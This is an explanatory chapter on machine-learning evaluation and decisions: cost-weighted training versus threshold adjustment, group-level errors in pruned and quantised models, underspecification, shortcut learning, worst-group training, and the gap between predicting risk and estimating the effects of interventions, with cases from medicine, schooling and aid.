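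Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a pattern in their images divides the group into two equal halves, with risks of 30% and 70%. If both classes have equal weight, using the pattern changes the best output from 0.5 for everyone to 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss on the group falls by 12%. If pneumonia patients have 99 times the weight of healthy patients, the best output changes from 0.990 to 0.977 and 0.996, and the loss falls by only 6%. If healthy patients had no weight, the best output would be 1 for every patient, whatever their images showed.

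However, the hospital would treat both the 30% and the 70% patients, so failing to separate them would do no direct harm. Near the hospital's threshold of 1%, weighting has the opposite effect. Splitting a group with a 1% risk into halves with risks of 0.5% and 1.5% lowers the ordinary loss by about 2% and the weighted loss by about 5%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it might work better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Their theory predicts worse decisions only if a network must learn coarse distinctions before it can make fine ones, which is plausible, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

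The main experiment used 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection with computer-generated labels. The researchers trained a 121-layer network to sort them by disease, including a class for images with no finding. In *weighted training*, the loss gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. In *later adjustment*, the network trained on ordinary cross-entropy, and the researchers then applied the weighting formula to its predictions. They compared both methods on held-out images, using the same loss as in weighted training.

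They did this for four diseases, and once more with weights that compensated for how rare each class was. A second experiment used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and an image model with 86 million parameters. In that experiment they gave the extra weight to the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran each method five times in every condition.

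The table gives the averages. Each correct classification adds to the decision score in proportion to the weight of its class, so a higher score is better. A lower weighted loss is better.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
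| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-ray classes by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Networks trained without the weighted loss and adjusted afterwards had a lower average weighted loss in all seven conditions than networks trained on it directly. For pneumonia the reduction was 7%, and it appeared in every run and at every stage of training. In every condition except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted ones.

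The gains in final decisions were smaller, with none for cardiomegaly or infiltration and almost none for cats. A better probability changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold, and most improvements do not. For pneumonia the decision score rose by 6%, but judging by the frequency of the disease in the training data, only about 55 test images showed it, so a handful of images could noticeably change the score. The scores are also somewhat too high for both methods, because each is the best that a run reached on the test images at any point in training. A hospital would have to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results.

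These networks chose among many classes, while the hospital only needs to know whether a patient has pneumonia. In earlier work on that yes-or-no question, three of the same researchers found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. Autor and colleagues suggest that weighting does more harm as the problem becomes more complex.

The X-ray results have another possible explanation. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warned that when a few examples have very large weights, a model in effect learns from only those examples and is more likely to pick up their accidental features. Only about 190 of the training images showed pneumonia. The experiments show that weighting did worse in these applications, but not whether this was due to such overfitting or to a weaker incentive to learn.

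### Where weighting helps

Weighting has a clear advantage when the model is too simple for the data. Byrd and Lipton (2018) give the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* The line must miss some points, and the weights determine which. Adjusting the predictions afterwards cannot produce a different line.

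Dmochowski and colleagues made this argument precise for classification. They proved that, with enough data, an ordinary model with an adjusted threshold is optimal if the model family contains the true probabilities. Otherwise, the best model in the family can depend on the costs of different errors. In one of their examples, a straight line has to separate two overlapping clouds of points with different shapes. As the cost ratio changes, the best line rotates, whereas moving the threshold only shifts the original line without changing its angle. The best lines for the two most extreme ratios are at right angles.

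They also tested a simple linear model on 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, where the cost of a mistake depended on the loan. Lending by an adjusted threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, and weighted training earned 19.8. These averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 18.1 and 14.7, but the difference was significant in a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant. Weighting helped little on two smaller data sets.

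At the other extreme, many large neural networks can classify every training example correctly. Training them doesn't require trading errors on one example against errors on another, so weighting the examples may have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer had a clear relationship with the share of test images classified as dogs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the effect.

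A hospital could therefore put a ratio of 99 to 1 into the loss and find that it has no effect on the trained network. Byrd and Lipton found that a common penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. But the balance between missed cases and false alarms then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with medicine. The X-ray networks did not have this problem, at least when the researchers scored them. They reached their best results within ten passes, and the weights had clearly changed their predictions.

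Some older experiments with neural networks favoured weighting. *Cost-aware Pre-training for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Deep Learning* (2015) describes a 1998 comparison by Kukar and Kononenko of four ways to bring costs into a network. Changing the loss consistently gave the lowest cost on test data, ahead of two methods that applied the costs at prediction. Khan, Hayat and colleagues reported in *Cost-Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data* (2015) that their cost-sensitive network outperformed resampling and other cost-sensitive classifiers. But their method adjusts the costs during training to handle rare classes, so the result is weak evidence about costs that a hospital has fixed in advance.

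More recent work has tried to identify the conditions that favour each method. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses retraining a network's last layer, and finds that weighting does better when two classes are mildly separated and worse when they are far apart. Sakho and colleagues studied decision trees, which classify cases through yes-or-no splits. When the true probability rose in a straight line with the input, weighted and unweighted trees offered the same trade-off between finding positive cases and avoiding false alarms. When the probability had an isolated peak and the trees could make only a limited number of splits, weighting did better. Sakho and colleagues also propose an indicator for judging whether a data set is likely to benefit from weighting.

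### The costs must still enter somewhere

These findings do not justify leaving the costs out. When Autor and colleagues scored the ordinary pneumonia network without adjusting its predictions, it did worse than weighted training on both the weighted loss and the decision score. The better result came from training without the costs and then applying them to the predictions. The study therefore counts against the assumption that an objective closer to the hospital's own will always train a better model. It took the diagnosis labels and the ratio of 99 to 1 as given, and if either were wrong, adjusting the predictions would fit them more closely to the wrong goal.

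With later adjustment, staff can also raise the threshold the same day if a shortage of beds makes false alarms more harmful, whereas a weighted model needs retraining. Two hospitals that disagree about the harm from each kind of error can share one model and set their own thresholds. Autor and colleagues note a similar result in research on fairness, where training without constraints and adjusting the decisions afterwards has often worked better than training with them.

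For a flexible network with well-calibrated predictions, ordinary training followed by a cost-based threshold is the better starting point. The case for weighting is stronger with a simple model, and a hospital can decide by training both ways and comparing the total errors on patients held back from training, with each missed case counted as 99 false alarms. A model with a low total may still miss many cases in a small group of patients.

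## What an average score leaves out

A hospital might test its pneumonia software on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have only one lung. If an update raises the number of wrong diagnoses in that group from 60 to 80, the group's error rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the error rate over all 10,000 patients rises by only 0.2 percentage points. If the update also corrects 20 mistakes among the other 9,900 patients, overall accuracy does not change.

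Accuracy, like the average loss in training, weights each group by its size. Many combinations of group error rates give the same accuracy, so two equally accurate models can give the same patient different diagnoses, even when every diagnosis in the records is correct.

### Removing most of a network

Developers often compress a neural network so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. One method, pruning, sets most of the network's parameters to zero, usually with little loss of accuracy. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested whether that small loss affects different people equally. They trained an 18-layer network to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and removed between 30% and 99% of its parameters in steps during training. They repeated this for 30 networks at each level of pruning to limit the effect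 of chance differences between networks.

Average accuracy was 94.73% for the full networks, 94.07% with 90% of the parameters removed and 93.39% with 95% removed. The table shows the results for each group with 95% removed, averaged over ten networks.

| Group | Type of error | Full network | 95% removed | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Labelled blond by mistake | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
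| Everyone else | Labelled blond by mistake | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6.3% |
| Men | Blond hair missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.4% |
| Everyone else | Blond hair missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.3% |
| Men | All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% |
| Everyone else | All errors | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where false positives rose by half for men and hardly at all for others. They link the difference to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training photographs, while other blonds made up 14%.

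In absolute terms, however, men's false positives rose by only 46 per 10,000, from a very low starting point. False negatives (blonds the network missed) rose more among everyone else, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. The figures therefore don't show that compression harmed men as a whole more than everyone else. The clearest harm was to older men, whose false positive rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%, while young men's went from 0.81% to 0.86%. The largest gap in the table existed before any pruning, when the network was nearly 95% accurate overall but missed 63% of blond men.

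The damage depends on how developers prune. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same photographs and type of network, but trained for longer and chose which parameters to remove across the whole network instead of layer by layer. They removed 90–95% of the parameters without a significant rise in bias, but removing more increased bias for some groups. They measured bias by how much a network exaggerated the links between an attribute and a group, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

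They also found that a full network trained only to recognise oval faces exaggerated the link between oval faces and gender by 15 percentage points, while one trained to recognise 40 attributes at once exaggerated it by 4.

### Finding affected cases without group labels

Comparing error rates by sex and age requires every test photograph to be labelled with both. Hooker and colleagues also describe a way to search for photographs affected by pruning without these labels. For each photograph, they compare the most common answer among the 30 full networks with the most common answer among the 30 pruned ones, and flag the photograph if the two differ. With 90% of the parameters removed, this method flagged 3,229 photographs, about 16% of the test set. Attributes that were rare in the training data were over-represented among the flagged photographs.

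A finer version ranks photographs by how many votes changed. If 25 of the full networks label a photograph "blond" and 12 of the pruned ones do, 13 votes have changed. Staff with time to check 200 photographs can start with those where the most votes changed.

The networks were right on only about half of the flagged photographs, which is weak evidence that the photographs are hard, because a photograph is flagged when two majorities disagree on a yes-or-no question, and one of them must be wrong. The method also cannot flag a photograph that both sets of networks usually get wrong, which probably excludes many of the blond men whom the full networks already missed. It cannot flag anything in the training data if every network classifies those photographs perfectly.

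People must then work out why each case was flagged. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. Eighty-five people examined 1,230 of the images. About 20% of the flagged images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. A flag may therefore lead an auditor to a poor label instead of a neglected group.

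### Compressed language models

Researchers have since found similar effects in language models, which developers often compress by *quantisation*, storing each parameter with less precision. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One test measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped link between gender and occupation. With one form of quantisation, this preference rose by about 6 percentage points on the male examples and fell by about 4 on the female ones, so the overall score barely changed.

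Scores for single occupations changed much more than the overall score. After one kind of pruning, the stereotyped preference for "secretary" fell by 53.1 points, while the overall score fell by 2.2. The 95% confidence interval for "secretary" is a fall of 14.1 to 77.7 points. The true fall is probably smaller than 53.1 points, because Wu and colleagues picked the most extreme of many subgroups, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large.

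The same study suggests that compression does not always do the most damage to whatever is rare. On one set of factual questions, compressed models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, although they were still most accurate on the well-known ones. Even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones. An auditor who checked only rare subjects would have missed many of these errors.

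*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions of them. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The automatic classifier that judged those answers overcounted changes on some of the data sets. On two multiple-choice tests, which did not need the classifier, 13–14% of answers switched. Quantised versions of one 14-billion-parameter model gave 10.3% fewer biased answers about short people and 7% more about men.

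Most of the switches occurred where the original model was unsure. Its least certain answers changed 10–20% of the time, and its most certain ones less than 2% of the time on most of the data sets. When two answers are nearly tied, a slight change to the parameters can reverse their order. A slight change can also reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

### Many models with the same score

Training starts from random numbers, and repeating it with different ones produces a different model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models with similar scores on held-out data. Because the score cannot distinguish between these models, an arbitrary choice such as the starting numbers determines how the system behaves in use.

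They demonstrated this by training five copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting points. From each copy, they then trained 20 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers next tested the models on sentences whose wording settled the answer, so the pronoun's gender should have made no difference. For each model, they measured how closely its use of gender followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

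Image networks showed the same effect. Fifty of them, again identical except for their starting points, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

BERT is tiny by current standards, but the problem has not clearly gone away in larger models. In the 2026 quantisation study, models with 14 billion parameters were no steadier than models with half a billion. Compression also changed which models looked least biased, moving one from fifth place to first on one test. A model chosen for its low bias can therefore lose that advantage when it is compressed.

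When models tie on average score, a developer can train several and pick the one that does best on an additional test, without giving up accuracy. This does not work if the unwanted behaviour raises that score.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term *shortcut* for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. A test with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, because rules based on position and shape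 give the same answers there.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network had a ranking accuracy of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave 0.861.

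When the researchers tested the same network on each hospital separately, its ranking accuracy was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 must therefore have come from telling the hospitals apart, which is easy for a network. One that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right about 99.95% of the NIH images.

The pneumonia model scored 0.815 at an outside hospital network in Indiana, but this figure is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The researchers found better evidence of the cause by building training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two original hospitals or about ten times as common at one as at the other. The tenfold difference improved results on new X-rays from those hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. Retraining the network from a different starting point would probably not help,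 because recognising the hospital improves the score on X-rays from the original hospitals.

It can also be hard to tell which shortcut a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that image networks depend strongly on texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-examined this by suppressing shape, texture and colour in turn, instead of making them conflict, and found that the networks relied mainly on local details of shape. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A test designed to detect a shortcut in one field may therefore miss the one that networks use in another.

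### Reporting errors by group

The simplest remedy is to publish each group's error rate beside the average. For the hair-colour network, this would have shown that it missed most blond men. In the lecture *Model Deployment Beyond Test Set Accuracy*, Hooker points out that this method requires developers to know which groups are at risk and to have complete labels for them. Labels are often missing because they are expensive to collect at scale, or because the law restricts recording race or gender. Fairness metrics that compare error rates across groups need the same labels.

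Error rates measured on small groups are also imprecise. If the software misdiagnoses 60 of the 100 patients with one lung, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 9,200 such patients. Because 1% of all patients have one lung, the hospital would need a random sample of about 920,000 people, or would need to seek out patients with one lung.

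D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in ten identically trained models for diagnosing skin conditions. The models' accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. For one of the darker types, with 109 photographs, chance could easily explain the variation. For another, with 798 photographs, the variation looked more systematic, but the researchers treat even that result as exploratory.

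Dividing a test set into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. Six skin types, three genders and five age bands make 90 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people would have about 111 in each if they were spread evenly. But broader groups can hide a problem, as when pruning doubled false positives for older men and barely changed them for young men.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also change what training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss over everyone with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

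$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training records in group $g$. A group of 1,000 records now matters as much as a group of 100,000 if its average loss is higher. They tested this on the same hair-colour task, with blond and dark-haired men and women as the four groups. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men.

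| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group training | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group training, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

The new objective did not help on its own. The network was large enough to classify every training photograph correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. Byrd and Lipton's class weights lost their effect on large networks for a similar reason. The objective worked when training stopped before the network fitted all the photographs. It also worked with a strong penalty on large parameters, which gave 86.7% accuracy in the worst group.

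The improvement lowered average accuracy. In 100,000 photographs with the same mix of people, about 850 would show blond men. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group training with early stopping would make about 400 fewer mistakes on them and about 3,400 more on everyone else. A developer who chose by average accuracy would reject the worst-group model. Whether it is the better model depends on how much harm each mistake does, and on whether a 59% error rate is acceptable for any group. These questions matter far more when a model makes a diagnosis than when it classifies hair colour.

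This method needs a group label on every training record, and researchers have tried to remove that requirement. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares methods that use group labels in training, methods that use them only to choose between finished models, and methods that don't use them at all. It judges all of them mainly by their lowest accuracy on any predefined group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses known groups to select the final version of every model it compares, including those trained without group labels. Its results for those models may therefore be too optimistic for a developer who has no group labels.

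People cannot label a group they have not thought of. Patients in Indiana were absent from the pneumonia network's training data, so worst-group training on the two original hospitals could not have included them. In the lecture, Hooker recommends holding back data that differ from the training set in a known way, such as records from a later period, another region or another device. A hospital could test on X-rays from a site that supplied no training data. This would require correct diagnoses but no record of patients' race or gender.

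## From a prediction to a decision

A school counsellor has time to help one of two students. A model correctly predicts that the first has an 80% chance of dropping out and the second a 40% chance. Help would lower these chances to 78% and 20%. A counsellor who chooses by risk would help the first student. If a district had 100 students of each kind and could help 100 of them, choosing by risk would prevent two dropouts on average, while helping the lower-risk students would prevent 20.

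The *effect* of an action is the difference between what happens to a person with it and what happens without it. Write $Y(1)$ for a student's outcome with help and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without. The average effect for students with characteristics $x$ is

$$\tau(x) = E\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,\big].$$

If $Y$ is 1 for a student who drops out, $\tau$ is −0.02 for the first kind of student and −0.20 for the second. A model trained on past records instead estimates how often similar students dropped out, given whatever help they received. Nobody can observe the effect on a single student, because each student either gets help or doesn't. But if a school assigns help at random, the difference in dropout rates between similar students with and without help estimates $\tau(x)$.

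An intervention can have little effect on someone at high risk. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to leave school because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring will not prevent.

### Why patients with asthma looked safe

The records can be most misleading about people who were already receiving a lot of help, such as the asthmatics with pneumonia in Tal's example, which Lipton also discusses. The research project behind the example, described in full in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer.

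Neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set their ranking accuracy was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The project also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules, and one of these rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the predicted risk to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the care that had kept their risk low.

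The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They could have retrained the networks without asthmatics, but nobody could interpret the networks to find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing just one weight by hand.

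Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 of the patients. This model has a separate risk curve for each fact about a patient. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier or more aggressive care.

A readable model makes such patterns easier to notice, but correcting them requires medical knowledge. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they can't estimate from the records by how much, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. For chest pain, it is unclear even whether it raises or lowers the risk. Withholding intensive care at random would provide the missing evidence, but it would be unethical.

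### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every middle-school student, calculated from more than 40 facts about the student, the school and the district. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores of about 215,000 students and found that the scores predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

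The ranking was less reliable for comparing students from different racial groups. Where the actual graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted about a 35% chance of graduating for White students and about 60% for other students. A school that worked down the list would have reached the White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped students, comparing those just below a cut-off with those just above it. For most students, the cut-off was a predicted 75.5% chance of graduating. Students below it were labelled high-risk, and those above it moderate-risk. Students this close to the cut-off are nearly alike, so if those labelled high-risk graduate more often, the label is probably the reason.

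Among 1,888 students near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have done nothing or helped a good deal. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who were at the greatest risk.

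Schools' failure to look at the scores probably doesn't explain the weak result, because the estimates cover only districts whose staff logged on at least once a year. It is harder to tell what the schools did next. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues report that it gave them no set guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did.

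A randomised trial of similar systems was not much more encouraging. The US Department of Education ran it in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A year is too short to see a change in graduation rates.

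### Reminding students about financial aid

The City University of New York had better evidence on effects because it had run an experiment. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, the university and the non-profit ideas42 sent text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. The reminders raised the share who applied by the university's priority deadline from 37% to 43%. A second trial, in 2018, raised it from 38% to 50%.

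*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the 2017 results to estimate what would have happened if the university had been able to remind only half of the students. The natural plan is to remind those least likely to apply on their own. The table compares this plan with other ways of choosing students, showing the effect of each as a share of the gain from reminding everyone.

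| Half of the students to remind | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated directly | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a simpler model | 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need a reminder most worked less well than choosing at random. Many of these students had probably dropped out or were far from applying, and a text message did little to change that. Reminding the students *most* likely to apply worked much better, though the university could not have known this without the experiment.

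The direct estimates came from a causal forest, which repeatedly splits students into groups whose effects differ as much as possible and compares reminded with unreminded students in each group. Effects are harder to estimate than risks because each effect is a difference between two noisy rates. In this experiment, effects also varied only moderately from student to student.

The simpler model first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is comparatively easy. It then assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds by the same amount. If the odds rise by half, a student with a 5% chance goes to 7.3%, one with a 50% chance goes to 60%, and one with a 90% chance goes to 93.1%. Students whose chances are near 50% gain the most, so the university should remind them first. The risk model was therefore useful once the experiment had shown how risk was related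 to the reminder's effect.

The relationship may be different for other kinds of help. An adviser who sat down with students and filled in the form might do the most for those whom text messages couldn't reach. Applying by the deadline, which was not binding, is itself a proxy for receiving aid and staying in college.

### The poorest or those who gain most

With the reminders, a planner could simply try to get as many applications as possible. Aid programmes for poor households must also choose between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most, because these may not be the same households. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied this in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages.

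The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that received the money and some in villages that didn't. From 16 facts such as household size and ownership of major assets, they predicted how much each household would spend without the money and how much the money would raise its spending. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, though a household could be in both. Without aid, the poorest half spent 45% less per person than the half that gained most. But the money raised total household spending 64% more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half.

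Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total, perhaps because they could more easily spare someone to start a business. GiveDirectly paid every household the same amount regardless of size, so a large total gain could still be modest for each person. There was some evidence that the poorest gained more on an index of food security, which is closer to a per-person measure.

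How to weigh poverty against gain is a moral question, and economists make the answer explicit with a welfare function $W$, which gives the social value of a standard of living. If a household would have $Y(0)$ without aid and gain $\tau$ from it, the value of helping is

$$W\big(Y(0)+\tau\big) - W\big(Y(0)\big).$$

Suppose one household lives on $100 a month and would gain $30, and another lives on $200 and would gain $50. If every dollar counts the same, the second household comes first. If $W$ is the logarithm, so that equal percentage gains have equal value, the first household comes first, because 30% is more than 25%. If the second household would gain $70 instead, or 35%, it would come first under the logarithm too.

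Haushofer and colleagues tried a range of welfare functions, some of which favoured the poor about as strongly as the logarithm does. In every case, the best selection of households included at least as many of those that gained most as of the poorest. In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Although the experiment showed how large the gains were, no experiment can determine $W$, so someone who believes that the poorest have the first claim on help, whatever they do with it, can accept all the figures and still reject the conclusion. The choice was also fairly narrow, since the programme had already used thatched roofs to restrict itself to poor households.

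### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that many predictive tools should be presumed illegitimate because of seven flaws, the first of which is the gap between prediction and effect. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight for close study.

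The eight tools score criminal defendants (COMPAS), families reported for child maltreatment (the Allegheny tool), job applicants (HireVue), college students (Navigate), borrowers (Upstart), patients (Impact Pro), life insurance applicants (Velogica) and Facebook users who may be at risk of suicide. The table lists the seven flaws, with Wang and colleagues' examples from these and other systems.

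| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. | Higher bail, set because of a high predicted risk, can make reoffending more likely. |
| The target differs from the goal. | Impact Pro predicted healthcare costs in place of health needs. |
| The training data differ from the cases in use. | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. |
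| Individual outcomes are hard to predict. | The company Epic claimed a ranking accuracy of at least 0.76 for its sepsis tool, but a 2021 study found 0.63. |
| Technical changes cannot remove unequal errors between groups. | When groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot give them equal false positive rates. |
| People have no practical way to contest a decision. | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. |
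| People change their behaviour in response. | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age. |

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They argue that the flaws come from the approach itself, so a better design would not remove them. To learn the effects of a loan or a prison sentence, for example, a developer would have to run experiments in each new setting and often wait years for the results. This would remove much of the appeal of a cheap tool that works anywhere.

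We cannot tell from the eight systems how common the flaws are, because Wang and colleagues chose them for their importance and for having enough documentation. Where evidence is partial, it is often because the developer disclosed too little for anyone to check. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be inconsistent, costly and biased, and a tool with several of the flaws might still do less harm than the officials it replaces. They argue that the burden of proof, which until now has fallen on critics, should fall on the developer.

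### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions seem to need only a prediction. In an earlier paper that Wang and colleagues dispute, Kleinberg and co-authors gave the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking one doesn't affect the weather, and everyone knows it keeps off the rain, so the decision-maker needs only a forecast.

Bail comes close to this. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied judges who must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Let $Y$ be 1 if the defendant misses court or commits a crime in the meantime. Jail makes both nearly impossible, so $Y(1)$ is about 0 and the effect of jail is

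$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0) \approx -\,Y(0).$$

Jailing a defendant with a 30% risk lowers that risk by about 30 percentage points, so ranking defendants by risk also ranks them by how much jail would reduce it. Judges seemed to react to irrelevant details of a case. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that decisions based on an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime and lower the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. To make the estimate, they had to work around the selective labels problem.

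The equation holds only when jail is the only action being considered. If a court can also send reminders of the hearing date, it might do more good by reminding someone with a 20% risk who forgets appointments than someone with a 40% risk who plans to flee. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection and say they have found no real decision in which an institution could identify the best action without studying the effects of its options. They add that focusing on prediction draws attention to jail and away from measures that would help defendants come to court.

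$Y$ also leaves out much of what a judge may care about, such as the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. A defendant may lose a job while in jail, and a judge may worry more about violence than about missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a prediction is useful only if its users make clear how it leads to a decision and specify all the outcomes they value. They checked violent crime and race, two concerns that a single risk score could have hidden.

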